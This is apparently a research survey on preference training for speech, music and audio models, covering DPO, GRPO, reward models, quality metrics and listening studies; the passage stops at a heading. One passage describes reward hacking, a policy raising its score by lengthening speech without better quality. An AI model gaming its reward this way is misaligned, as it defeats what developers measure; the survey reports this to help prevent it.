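# Preference learning for audio generation and understanding: methods, applications, evaluation and gaps

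## How models generate and interpret audio, and how preference training works

Preference learning methods train a model on judgments that one output is better than another. In a typical case, a listener hears two synthetic readings of the same sentence and picks the more natural one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce speech like the chosen reading and less likely to produce speech like the other. The same idea applies to models that generate music and sound effects, and to models that transcribe recordings or answer questions about them.

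Preference training came to audio from text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its history from early work on control problems, through text summarisation, to ChatGPT, whose release made the approach famous. Speech lagged behind, and Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, found only a handful of works that applied preference training to it.

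### Audio tokens, diffusion and flow models, and audio-language models

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, 44,100 per second at a common sampling rate. That is far too many for a language model to predict one at a time, so most speech generators first convert the sound into audio tokens, discrete codes that each represent a short slice, or frame, of it. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tokeniser as having three components. An encoder converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors, one per frame. A quantiser replaces each vector with entries from one or more codebooks (learned lists of vectors), so that a few integers represent the frame. A decoder converts the integers back into sound. In residual vector quantisation, a popular scheme, the first codebook supplies a rough match and each later one encodes the remaining error.

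*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Audio8-TTS, a speech synthesiser whose tokeniser produces 21.5 frames per second and ten codes per frame. Each code is an index into a codebook of 4,096 entries. Ten seconds of speech therefore become 215 frames, or 2,150 integers, which a language model can generate much as it would generate words. Frame rates differ widely between tokenisers. The survey by Mousavi and colleagues lists 12.5 per second for Mimi and 75 or 150 for EnCodec. According to *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026), AudioLM showed that a language model generating such codes can continue speech coherently, and VALL-E showed that it can adopt the voice of a speaker absent from its training data.

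Researchers often divide the codes into acoustic tokens, which a tokeniser learns by reconstructing waveforms, and semantic tokens, which come from networks trained to capture the content of speech. The term "semantic" is misleading because these tokens mostly encode phonetic units and carry little meaning in the ordinary sense, as Mousavi and colleagues point out. They also find that the boundary between the two types has blurred.

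Diffusion and flow models work without a sequence of codes. They begin with random noise and turn it into audio through a series of small steps. TangoFlux, the text-to-audio model that Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) present in *TANGOFLUX*, is a flow model. During training it takes a compressed representation a of a real recording and a sample of noise n, and mixes them in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

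z = (1 − t) · a + t · n

The network receives the mixture z, the value of t and a text description such as "birds chirping and thunder", and learns to predict n − a, the direction from the recording to the noise. To generate a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards, in 50 steps in the main tests. A 515-million-parameter model generates 30 seconds of audio this way in 3.7 seconds on one graphics processor. Diffusion models work similarly, but they usually learn to predict the added noise, and their results depend more on the schedule for adding noise. According to Hung and colleagues, they also tend to need many more steps for this task.

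An audio-language model is a language model that accepts audio as input and answers in text, speech or both. Given a street recording and the question "Is the speaker indoors?", it might answer that the speaker is probably outdoors because traffic is passing. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) compares two forms of audio input: continuous embeddings, which keep fine acoustic detail, and discrete tokens, which match the format a language model already uses for text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists dozens of these systems, including Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and Kimi-Audio, and marks which are full-duplex, meaning they can take in speech while they are speaking.

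### Why imitating recordings is not enough

All these models first learn by imitation. For a token model, the training loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the code in the actual recording. Minimising this likelihood loss over thousands of hours of speech yields a model that produces intelligible speech, but the loss does not capture everything that matters in the output.

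A speaker can say "She left on Tuesday" with the stress on *she*, *left* or *Tuesday*, quickly or slowly, and with relief or annoyance, and most of these readings are acceptable. A prompt for slow piano music in a minor key has even more acceptable answers. The training set usually contains only one rendering of each, and the loss rewards only the probability the model assigns to that rendering, so the model is penalized for favoring a better performance. Over the whole corpus, the model learns to reproduce renderings, including dull ones, about as often as people produced them. The loss also doesn't weight errors by how noticeable they are to listeners. A wrong code that causes an audible click can raise the loss no more than one that makes no audible difference.

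*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general point with computer code. A model trained on code by programmers of every skill level should recognise common mistakes, but its users want it to write like the rare good programmer. Lambert adds that imitation adjusts the model one token at a time towards one specific answer, while preference training works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid. This matters for speech because rhythm and intonation belong to the whole utterance, and no single audio code contains them.

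Preference training asks listeners to compare clips rather than rate each one. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* that people struggle to rate quality consistently on an absolute scale but can reliably tell which of two outputs is better. Comparisons are also easier to obtain than demonstrations, because almost anyone can say which of two sung phrases sounds better, but few people could record a better one.

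### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The classic way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the generator to score well on it. The reward model takes an input x (a sentence to read, or a description of a sound) and an output y (an audio clip) and returns a single number r(x, y).

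The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to choices. If clip A has score r_A and clip B has score r_B, the probability that a listener prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function and σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference counts, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give 0.69 as well. The numbers have no absolute meaning, and a score of 1.2 does not by itself make a clip good.

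To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the preference pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the listener chose A and 1.17 if the listener chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Lambert explains that the reward model is usually an existing network with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and that developers commonly pass through the data only once to avoid overfitting. The formula assumes that each clip has one underlying strength and that disagreement is noise around it. If half the listeners love a breathy voice and the other half dislike it, the fitted model predicts a 50% chance of either choice and doesn't capture the split between the two groups.

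Next comes training of the generator, called the policy at this stage. The goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability it assigns to output y given input x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. The average covers inputs from a dataset and the outputs that the policy generates for them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's outputs, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences from the reference model. With β = 0.1, a clip that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 reward points.

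Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason concerns reward hacking, which is raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure, and sometimes while making it worse. Cai and colleagues anticipated this problem in speech. They had trained a scoring model to give lower scores to clips with shortened pauses, realized that a policy could gain reward by producing longer speech, and added a separate penalty on duration. A KL penalty discourages such shortcuts but does not eliminate them.

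Developers use reinforcement learning because the policy picks discrete tokens, so they cannot simply pass gradients from the reward back through the generated output. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, samples outputs and shifts the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adds a second network that estimates the expected reward at each token, and limits how far one update can change the probability of the sampled tokens.

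### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO requires several large models in memory and fresh sampling throughout training. DPO, direct preference optimisation, reaches the same objective from preference pairs with one loss and no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

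The best policy is the reference model, tilted towards outputs with high reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it directly. For a ten-second clip from the Audio8-TTS tokeniser it would have 4,096 to the power of 2,150 terms. But the equation can be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What is left is a loss written entirely in probabilities that the two models can report:

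loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) ] )

with y_c the chosen output, y_r the rejected one, and the average taken over all pairs. In an audio token model, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of every code in the clip.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the chosen clip by 0.5 and lowers that of the rejected clip by 1.5. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60. Updates are larger for pairs that the policy orders badly, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their experiments on text models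 of up to six billion parameters, DPO was at least as good as RLHF with PPO for sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs. Hung and colleagues note that this gap can widen while both outputs become less probable, so a model can improve on its training objective while moving away from the examples people preferred. Flow models need a different form of the loss because they do not readily provide the probability of a finished clip.

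### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a text model for mathematics, and has since spread to speech. For each input the policy generates a group of G outputs, and a scorer gives them rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of output i, a measure of how much better it did than its peers, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

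where mean is the group's average and std its standard deviation. Four readings of a sentence with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first reading and lowers that of every token in the last. The group average does the job of PPO's second network, which saves memory. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of an update and places the KL penalty directly in the loss. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups held 64 outputs and the penalty had a weight of 0.04.

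Because of the division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce exactly the same four advantages as the rewards above, even though the differences between them may be only noise in the scorer. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division because it also gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Cai and colleagues keep the division but set a minimum value for the standard deviation of each of their scores, so that a group of near-identical clips cannot produce a large update.

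Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while GRPO learns from samples generated by the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, on mathematics problems, training on correct answers from the current policy beat training on correct answers from the starting model. The advantage appeared late in training, once the policy had diverged from the starting model. Fresh samples require more computation in audio than in mathematics, because a decoder must turn the codes into sound and a scoring model must then process that sound.

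### Where the training signal comes from

The source of a judgment matters a great deal when interpreting a study's results, even though neither the DPO loss nor the GRPO advantage depends on who or what supplied it.

The most direct way to get preference data is to have people listen to two or more outputs and say which is better. Developers use the answers as preference pairs or fit a reward model to them. Collecting the answers is slow and expensive, and they reflect what those listeners paid attention to under the instructions they were given.

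Automatically built preference pairs, which are ordered by a rule, a metric or a model instead of a listener, are a cheaper source of data. Hung and colleagues, for instance, generate five clips for each text description, rank them with a model that measures how well a clip matches the text, and take the top clip as chosen and the bottom one as rejected. These pairs have the same form as human preference data, so the DPO loss also applies to them. However, the policy learns to favour clips that the ranking model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

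Developers can also train without preference pairs by using an automatic score as the reward, usually with GRPO. In speech synthesis, a common reward is how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes the generated clip. Strictly speaking, this involves no preferences, because a program counts the wrong words and nobody compares clips. It resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert treats that as a separate branch of training, but the audio literature groups training on automatic scores with preference learning. Broukhim and colleagues say their review includes work without comparisons, as long as it trains an audio model in a reinforcement learning loop.

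Some studies use rewards that reflect listeners' preferences indirectly. Cai and colleagues ranked six synthesisers in a blind listening study and trained a scoring model on clips from four of them to reproduce the listeners' order. They held back the other two synthesisers to test the model, and used its score as a GRPO reward. Listeners do not rate clips during GRPO training, but the reward is still based on their preferences, unlike a count of transcription errors.

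### Measures of audio quality

An automatic judge is any metric, reward model or prompted audio-language model that scores audio in place of a listener. Researchers measure how well a judge agrees with people using pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs that it ranks the same way listeners did. The table lists the measures that recur in this field, including those that rely on listeners.

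| Measure | What it compares | Who or what judges | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | A transcript of the generated speech with the text it was meant to contain | Speech recogniser | Lower |
| Speaker similarity (SIM) | The voice in the generated speech with the voice in a reference recording | Speaker-embedding network | Higher |
| Mean opinion score (MOS) | Each clip, on its own, with a rating scale, usually 1 to 5 | Listeners | Higher |
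| Comparative MOS | Two versions of the same content with each other, often from −3 to +3 | Listeners | Higher for the preferred system |
| MUSHRA | Several systems' versions with a reference and with deliberately degraded clips, from 0 to 100 | Listeners | Higher |
| PESQ | A processed speech signal with the clean original | Fixed model of human hearing | Higher |
| Fréchet audio distance (FAD) | A whole set of generated clips with a set of real recordings | Audio-embedding network | Lower |
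| CLAP score | A clip with a text description | Joint text-and-audio embedding network | Higher |

Word error rate (WER) is the number of words the recogniser substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the intended text is "the train leaves at nine" and the recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech as "the train leaves at five", one of the five words is wrong and the WER is 20%. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, researchers count characters instead. WER was developed to test recognisers, but researchers also use it as a proxy for the intelligibility of synthetic speech, so a recogniser's mistake counts against the synthesiser.

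SIM and the CLAP score are both cosine similarities between embeddings, which are vectors that a trained network assigns to its inputs so that similar inputs lie close together. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. SIM compares two pieces of speech, while the CLAP score compares an audio clip with a sentence. Both scores depend on the network used, and Cai and colleagues warn that SIM values from different speaker encoders are not directly comparable. They also observe that neither WER nor SIM captures delivery, rhythm or timing, so speech can score well on both and still sound synthetic. The CLAP score risks being circular when the same network ranks the training pairs and grades the finished model. Hung and colleagues reduce this problem by using a different version of CLAP for each task, though two such closely related networks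 may well make the same mistakes.

FAD says nothing about any single clip. A network embeds every clip in both sets, and the measure then compares the two clouds of vectors by their averages μ and covariance matrices Σ, with g for generated and r for real:

FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low value means that the generated clips resemble real audio as a collection, but individual clips may not match their prompts.

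MOS is the simplest listening test to run, but it gives listeners the fewest fixed points of comparison. Broukhim and colleagues observe that people who rate clips one by one tend to judge each against those they heard before, so averages of 4.1 in one study and 4.3 in another may differ because of the other clips played, not because of quality. Comparative MOS avoids this by presenting two versions together. In MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), listeners rate several systems side by side, along with an unlabelled copy of the reference and at least one degraded anchor. Researchers can discard ratings from anyone who gives the hidden reference a poor mark, since that person is probably not listening carefully.

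Studies often use best-of-N selection to test an automatic judge. The model generates N outputs for the same input, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This compares the candidates only with each other and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The kept clip's score tends to rise with N because the system always picks the highest, so a higher score alone isn't evidence of better audio. If the selected clips also do better on a different measure or with a panel of listeners, the judge's scores reflect a real difference between the clips. Hung and colleagues ran this check with CLAP as the judge before they trained on its rankings, and found that selection improved their other objective metrics.

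## Listening experiments on how far people agree about audio

Two people who hear the same pair of clips often choose differently. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how much people disagree and whether they judge answers differently when they hear them instead of reading them. They took 100 exchanges, each with two candidate answers to the user's last message, from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. One group read the answers, and another heard the same words in a neutral synthetic voice from Kokoro, an open speech synthesiser. Both groups read the earlier conversation on screen.

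Each participant judged 20 exchanges. The answers came one after the other, and listeners had to play each clip to the end before they could replay it. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Of 106 recruits, 12 failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer. The other 94 were 46 listeners and 48 readers, and each group gave each answer about nine ratings.

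### One rater and nine raters

The main measure in the study is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves. The rest comes from harsh and lenient raters, and from whatever else makes one person's rating of one answer hard to predict. A value of 1 means that everyone gave each answer the same score. Near 0, a score depends hardly at all on the answer. A single listener's rating had a reliability of 0.31 and a single reader's 0.24. Averaging cancels some of the individual variation, so the mean of k ratings has a higher reliability:

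r_k = k · r_1 / (1 + (k − 1) · r_1)

where r_1 is the single-rater value. With 9.2 ratings per answer this gives 0.81 for audio, and with 8.9 it gives 0.74 for text. Three audio ratings would reach only 0.58. The difference between audio and text is small enough to be chance.

The 0.81 applies to scores for individual answers, but preference training relies on judgements of which of two answers to the same message is better. Those judgements are harder to reproduce, because some of the variation between answers comes from messages where both were good or both were poor. When Broukhim and colleagues drew one rater at random, that person's favourite matched the whole panel's on 60% of audio prompts and 61% of text prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was higher when an AI model's ratings of the two answers were further apart. One person picked the panel's winner 76% of the time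 on the fifth of audio prompts with the largest gap in ratings, and 52% of the time where the gap was smallest. The researchers suggest using two raters for prompts with the largest gap and three for the rest.

The average ratings of listeners and readers favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. The researchers conclude that preferences collected on text may not carry over to speech, but this figure is weak evidence because agreement within each panel was about as low. On a subset of 30 prompts, two random halves of the same panel chose the same winner 56% of the time for audio and 54% for text. Half-panels are noisier than full ones, so full panels would probably agree somewhat more often. A statistical model of the rating gaps offers stronger support. The average effect of hearing an answer instead of reading it was close to zero, but the effect varied between prompts by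 more than chance would explain.

The most extreme cases suggest that listeners may mark down superfluous content more than readers do because they can't skip it. When one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the three-fact answer 82 and the one-fact answer 48, while listeners scored them 58 and 91. In another exchange, one answer included an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers scored it 68 and the other answer 66, but listeners scored them 34 and 75.

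### Order, length and narrow margins

Both groups favoured whichever answer came second, by an estimated 2.6 points on the 100-point scale. Developers can vary the order to balance out this recency effect across a panel, but it still distorts individual choices. Listeners have to hear two clips one after the other, unlike readers, who can see two short texts side by side. In 23% of trials, listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second.

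Longer answers scored higher with both readers and listeners. The same increase in length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The researchers attribute the difference to listeners being unable to see at a glance how long an answer is.

Listeners also rated the two options closer together when they picked a winner, 28 points apart on average compared with 42 for readers. A developer who turns ratings into preference pairs using a cut-off chosen on text would therefore discard many audio pairs as ties even though listeners had a preference.

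Two follow-up tests, on 30 prompts each, examined whether the flat voice caused these narrow margins. In the first, 48 new listeners heard three other voices. Two produced average gaps of 28 and 26 points, close to the 29 for the original voice on these prompts and well below the 41 for text. The third, Chatterbox, a synthesiser whose pitch varied almost twice as much, produced a gap of 37. However, it also spoke faster, and its difference from the original voice was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Expressiveness is therefore a plausible explanation, but not an established one.

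In the second test, participants heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. The gap was 17 points when both speakers had the same voice and 29 when each had a separate voice. On the same prompts, the gap was 19 in the original audio group and 32 in the original text group. The one-voice result is hard to interpret because 10 of the group's 22 members used only a narrow part of the scale, which shrinks every gap. The slower half of that group, who seem to have paid more attention, had a gap of 20, close to that of the original audio group. The advantage of longer answers almost disappeared in both groups.

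The experiment concerns the content of answers read aloud, and the researchers replaced clips that had mispronunciations or audible faults. The results therefore do not extend to judgments of voice quality or to music. They also do not extend to speech written to be heard, because chatbots wrote the answers to be read on a screen. All the participants lived in the United States, and most were native English speakers. Even with a single voice, listeners who rated a clip's audio quality higher also tended to rate its answer higher, so sound and content were hard to separate.

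*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rougher figure for voice quality. The researchers had people rate how human 6,579 synthetic dialogues sounded, with an average of 6.8 raters per clip. They randomly split each clip's raters into two groups, and the groups' averages correlated at 0.53, which they call strong agreement. Applied in reverse, the formula above gives a reliability of about 0.25 for one rater and 0.70 for all of a clip's raters, so people seem to agree about naturalness roughly as much as they agree about the quality of a spoken answer.

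### Comparisons and absolute ratings

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, prefer comparisons to ratings for music because people use rating scales differently and change how they use them. The cross-modality experiment provides evidence on both problems. Among the original listeners, on the spoken-history test prompts, 17% of the variation in ratings came from the answers and 26% from people who rated everything high or everything low. Asking one person to compare two answers removes that 26% but not the remaining 57%. Average ratings held steady over sessions of about 47 minutes, although this does not rule out changes from one day to the next.

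The evidence that ratings depend on the other items in a test is much stronger. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with ratings of 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesisers with some natural recordings, then ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. The worst of the top 11 scored 1.28 points lower on the five-point scale when the poorer systems were removed. Listeners had adjusted their use of the scale to the range of quality they heard, though they kept some absolute sense of quality and still gave high marks more often than low ones. Narrowing the range also made differences easier to detect. Of the 55 pairs in the top 11, two differed significantly in the original test and 25 in the new one.

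Cooper and Yamagishi note that the synthesiser Tacotron 2 received a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 paper. The tests differed in many ways, but better competing systems in the later tests probably explain some of the fall. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers to include competing systems in their own listening tests instead of quoting MOS values from other papers.

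Direct comparisons can give more repeatable results than separate ratings. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) reran listening tests at Google for 40 pairs of speech systems. Each pair had a direct comparison (an AB test) and two separate MOS tests, with around 1,000 clips per test and one rating per clip. The AB results correlated at 0.975 with their repeats, while the difference between the two MOS results correlated at only 0.835. This advantage was specific to systems of similar quality, since MOS differences between randomly paired systems repeated almost as well as the AB results, at 0.945. Individual MOS results were also stable when the set-up stayed the same, changing by an average of 0.015 points over roughly a year.

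Camp and colleagues also found that standard error estimates were too small, by a factor of 2.8 for MOS and 1.7 for AB. The usual formula treats every rating as independent, but each listener supplies many ratings. A narrow confidence interval based on thousands of ratings from a few dozen people may therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

In *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024) compared MOS, AB and best-worst scaling (BWS), in which listeners pick the best and worst of several clips. They ran new tests on clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition. They judged the three designs "broadly equally valid", and found that MOS may be neither the fastest nor the easiest for listeners. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) points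 out that the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of systems. Covering every pair among 187 systems would take 17,391 comparisons.

Research on emotion tends to favour comparisons over ratings. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) draws on psychology, neuroscience and other fields to argue that people judge feelings against a reference point rather than on a fixed scale. *Grounding truth via ordinal annotation* (2015) found that annotators agreed more when they used a ranking tool than when they gave continuous ratings, although they were annotating video.

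Unlike ratings, a binary choice between two clips does not record how strong the preference is. Someone who would score the clips 71 and 70 and someone who would score them 95 and 20 produce the same label, so the Bradley-Terry loss treats them identically. Researchers also cannot correct an individual binary choice for recency afterwards, which is why Broukhim and colleagues recommend continuous ratings for audio. A graded comparison keeps much of the benefit of both ratings and direct choices. Camp and colleagues used a seven-point scale like that of comparative MOS, and *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026) describes a similar one, on which listeners say whether a clip is "slightly closer", "closer" or "clearly closer" to a reference in emotion. For similar systems, a direct comparison that records strength of preference and varies the order of the clips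 seems the best-supported format.

### Cleaner labels and fewer of them

Speech-emotion researchers dealt with low agreement long before anyone applied RLHF to audio, mostly by discarding doubtful labels. *Using Agreement on Direction of Change to Build Rank-Based Emotion Classifiers* (Parthasarathy, Cowie and Busso, 2016) builds on the observation that annotators are more consistent about contrasts than about absolute scores. If one annotator rates two passages 2 and 3 for excitement and another rates them 4 and 5, their scores never match, but both heard excitement rise. The method keeps such a pair when enough annotators agree on the direction. Parthasarathy and Busso later applied this idea to whole sentences in *Preference-Learning with Qualitative Agreement for Sentence Level Emotional Annotations*, arguing that simple averaging hides useful information in the individual ratings.

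According to the 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues, a moderate agreement threshold was enough in the 2016 work for arousal (how excited a speaker sounds), valence (how positive) and expectation. For power (how much in control a speaker sounds), results improved when the researchers required full agreement.

In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), five listeners labelled each of 6,902 recordings of acted emotions. The table gives the paper's cumulative results for increasingly lenient thresholds.

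| Recordings kept | Number | Share of all | Most common label matches the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five listeners agree | 1,792 | 26% | 100% |
| At least four agree | 3,701 | 54% | 93% |
| At least three agree | 5,771 | 84% | 84% |
| No filter | 6,902 | 100% | 79% |

Keeping only the recordings on which every listener agrees removes all mismatches between intended and perceived emotion, but it also discards three quarters of the data. The remaining recordings are likely to be the most obvious ones, so a model trained on them would have few examples of subtle or mixed emotion. A mismatch is also not always the listener's mistake, since an actor who intends sadness may sound tired.

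With a rating margin, researchers similarly form a preference pair from two independently rated clips only if the scores differ by some minimum. According to the review, larger margins gave more reliable labels, but a 2017 model by Parthasarathy, Lotfian and Busso did well with margins of 1 or 2 points on a five-point scale and worse beyond that. Close pairs are noisy, but a model can learn fine distinctions from them. Margins can also inflate accuracy on a test set. Kim and colleagues built some of their music pairs from expert ratings at least 0.5 points apart, and their reward model ordered 91% of these correctly, against 67% for pairs that crowdworkers had compared directly. Easier pairs are an obvious part of the explanation, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

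Clip length also affects agreement. The review describes a 2023 study by Wu, Dang and colleagues in which annotators agreed more about changes in emotion over five-second segments than over one- or three-second segments. In that range, then, longer clips raise agreement without discarding data. The gain may not continue for a 30-second piece of music, because by the end a listener may be judging mainly the last few seconds.

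### Noise or taste

Listeners may disagree because they are unsure or because their tastes differ. Raters in MusicRL, a music generation project, agreed on 60% of pairs. This rate could arise if all listeners shared the same leaning but were unsure, each picking the better clip 72% of the time, because two such listeners would agree with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60. It could also arise if every listener were certain but 28% had the opposite taste on each pair. In practice, both probably contribute.

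Researchers interpret similarly low agreement in opposite ways. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.413, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It treats this as a defect and recommends dropping recordings with an agreement score below 0.71. Removing the recordings people disagreed on raises alpha almost automatically, so the increase does not show that the annotators became more reliable. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) attributes its low alpha to the complexity of emotion, not to poor annotation. That may be right, but two or three expert labels per clip cannot establish it.

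Adding raters also does not show whether people disagree because their own judgments vary or because their tastes differ. *SpeechCritic* (2026) describes collecting 20 annotations for each of 30 speech comparisons to see whether the majority choice of three people holds up in a larger panel. This is a sensible test of the majority label, but a 14-to-6 split could have either cause. The reruns by Camp and colleagues have the same limitation, since they show that the average of a large panel repeats well but do not track whether individuals repeat their own choices. In the cross-modality experiment, each person rated each answer once, so the unexplained 57% mixes momentary noise with stable differences of taste.

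The most direct way to separate them is to play the same pair to the same listener again days later, with the order reversed. In the example above, the unsure listeners would repeat their choice about 60% of the time and the certain ones every time. In a second design, each listener judges many pairs that differ in one known respect, such as breathiness or tempo. If a person's choices on half of the pairs predict their choices on the other half better than the panel's average does, that person has a stable taste of their own.

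How a developer should handle disputed pairs depends on whether the disagreement is noise or taste. If it is noise, adding raters will recover the shared preference, and filtering out disputed pairs will mostly remove errors. If it is taste, adding raters will only measure the split more precisely, and filtering will remove the clips on which listeners really differ. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn the preferences listeners share, but not how the minority's preferences differ.

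## Tests of automatic judges against human listeners

Training a generator takes far more judgments than a listening panel can easily supply, so developers often use an automatic judge. To check whether it is good enough, researchers compare its scores with choices or ratings people have already made. Since people disagree about audio, even an excellent judge will not match all of their judgments, and its measured accuracy depends on which comparisons the researchers include.

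### How researchers test a judge

Pairwise accuracy is the most direct measure, and guessing yields 50%. Researchers usually drop pairs that listeners called a tie, and some also drop pairs on which listeners disagreed. Both steps leave easier pairs, which raises accuracy. The judge in *SpeechCritic* compares two Japanese renderings of an English recording, and three native Japanese speakers voted on each of 290 test pairs. After its first stage of training, the judge matched the majority on 82% of unanimous pairs and 52% of pairs split two to one. Its accuracy over all pairs was 70%, so dropping the split pairs would have raised its score by 12 points.

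Agreement scores also depend on how ties are counted. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue with several speakers, gives half credit when the judge or the listener declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Its judge agreed with individual annotators 65% to 73% of the time, depending on the quality rated, and with the most common human label 66% to 82% of the time. Under this rule, a judge that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%, so these figures are not comparable with accuracies on pairs without ties.

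If listeners have rated clips or systems one by one, researchers often use a rank correlation instead. They rank n items by the judge's scores and by the listeners' averages, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and compute Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation is 1 when the judge and the listeners rank the systems in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. A judge that matches the listeners' order of five systems except for swapping two neighbours scores 0.9. Pearson's correlation uses the scores instead of the ranks.

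A judge is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often listeners prefer the clips it favors. For example, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a difference of 0.85 between two clips' scores into a 70% probability that listeners prefer the higher-scoring clip, so listeners should choose that clip in about 70% of such pairs. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group the pairs by score difference and average the gap between predicted and observed rates across the groups. A judge with a low error can still be inaccurate, because one that gives every choice a 55% probability and is right 55% of the time has no calibration error.

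These figures may not hold for new generators, which may have faults that were absent from the judge's training data. A strict test therefore uses output from systems that were not represented in that data. Judges that take both clips in one prompt also need to be checked for position bias, since they may favour a clip because it comes first or second. *SpeechCritic* tested eight prompted audio-language models and found that several strongly favoured one position. Another, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, gave an overall tie on 78% of comparisons, although the instructions required it to pick a winner.

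### Ranking systems and choosing between clips

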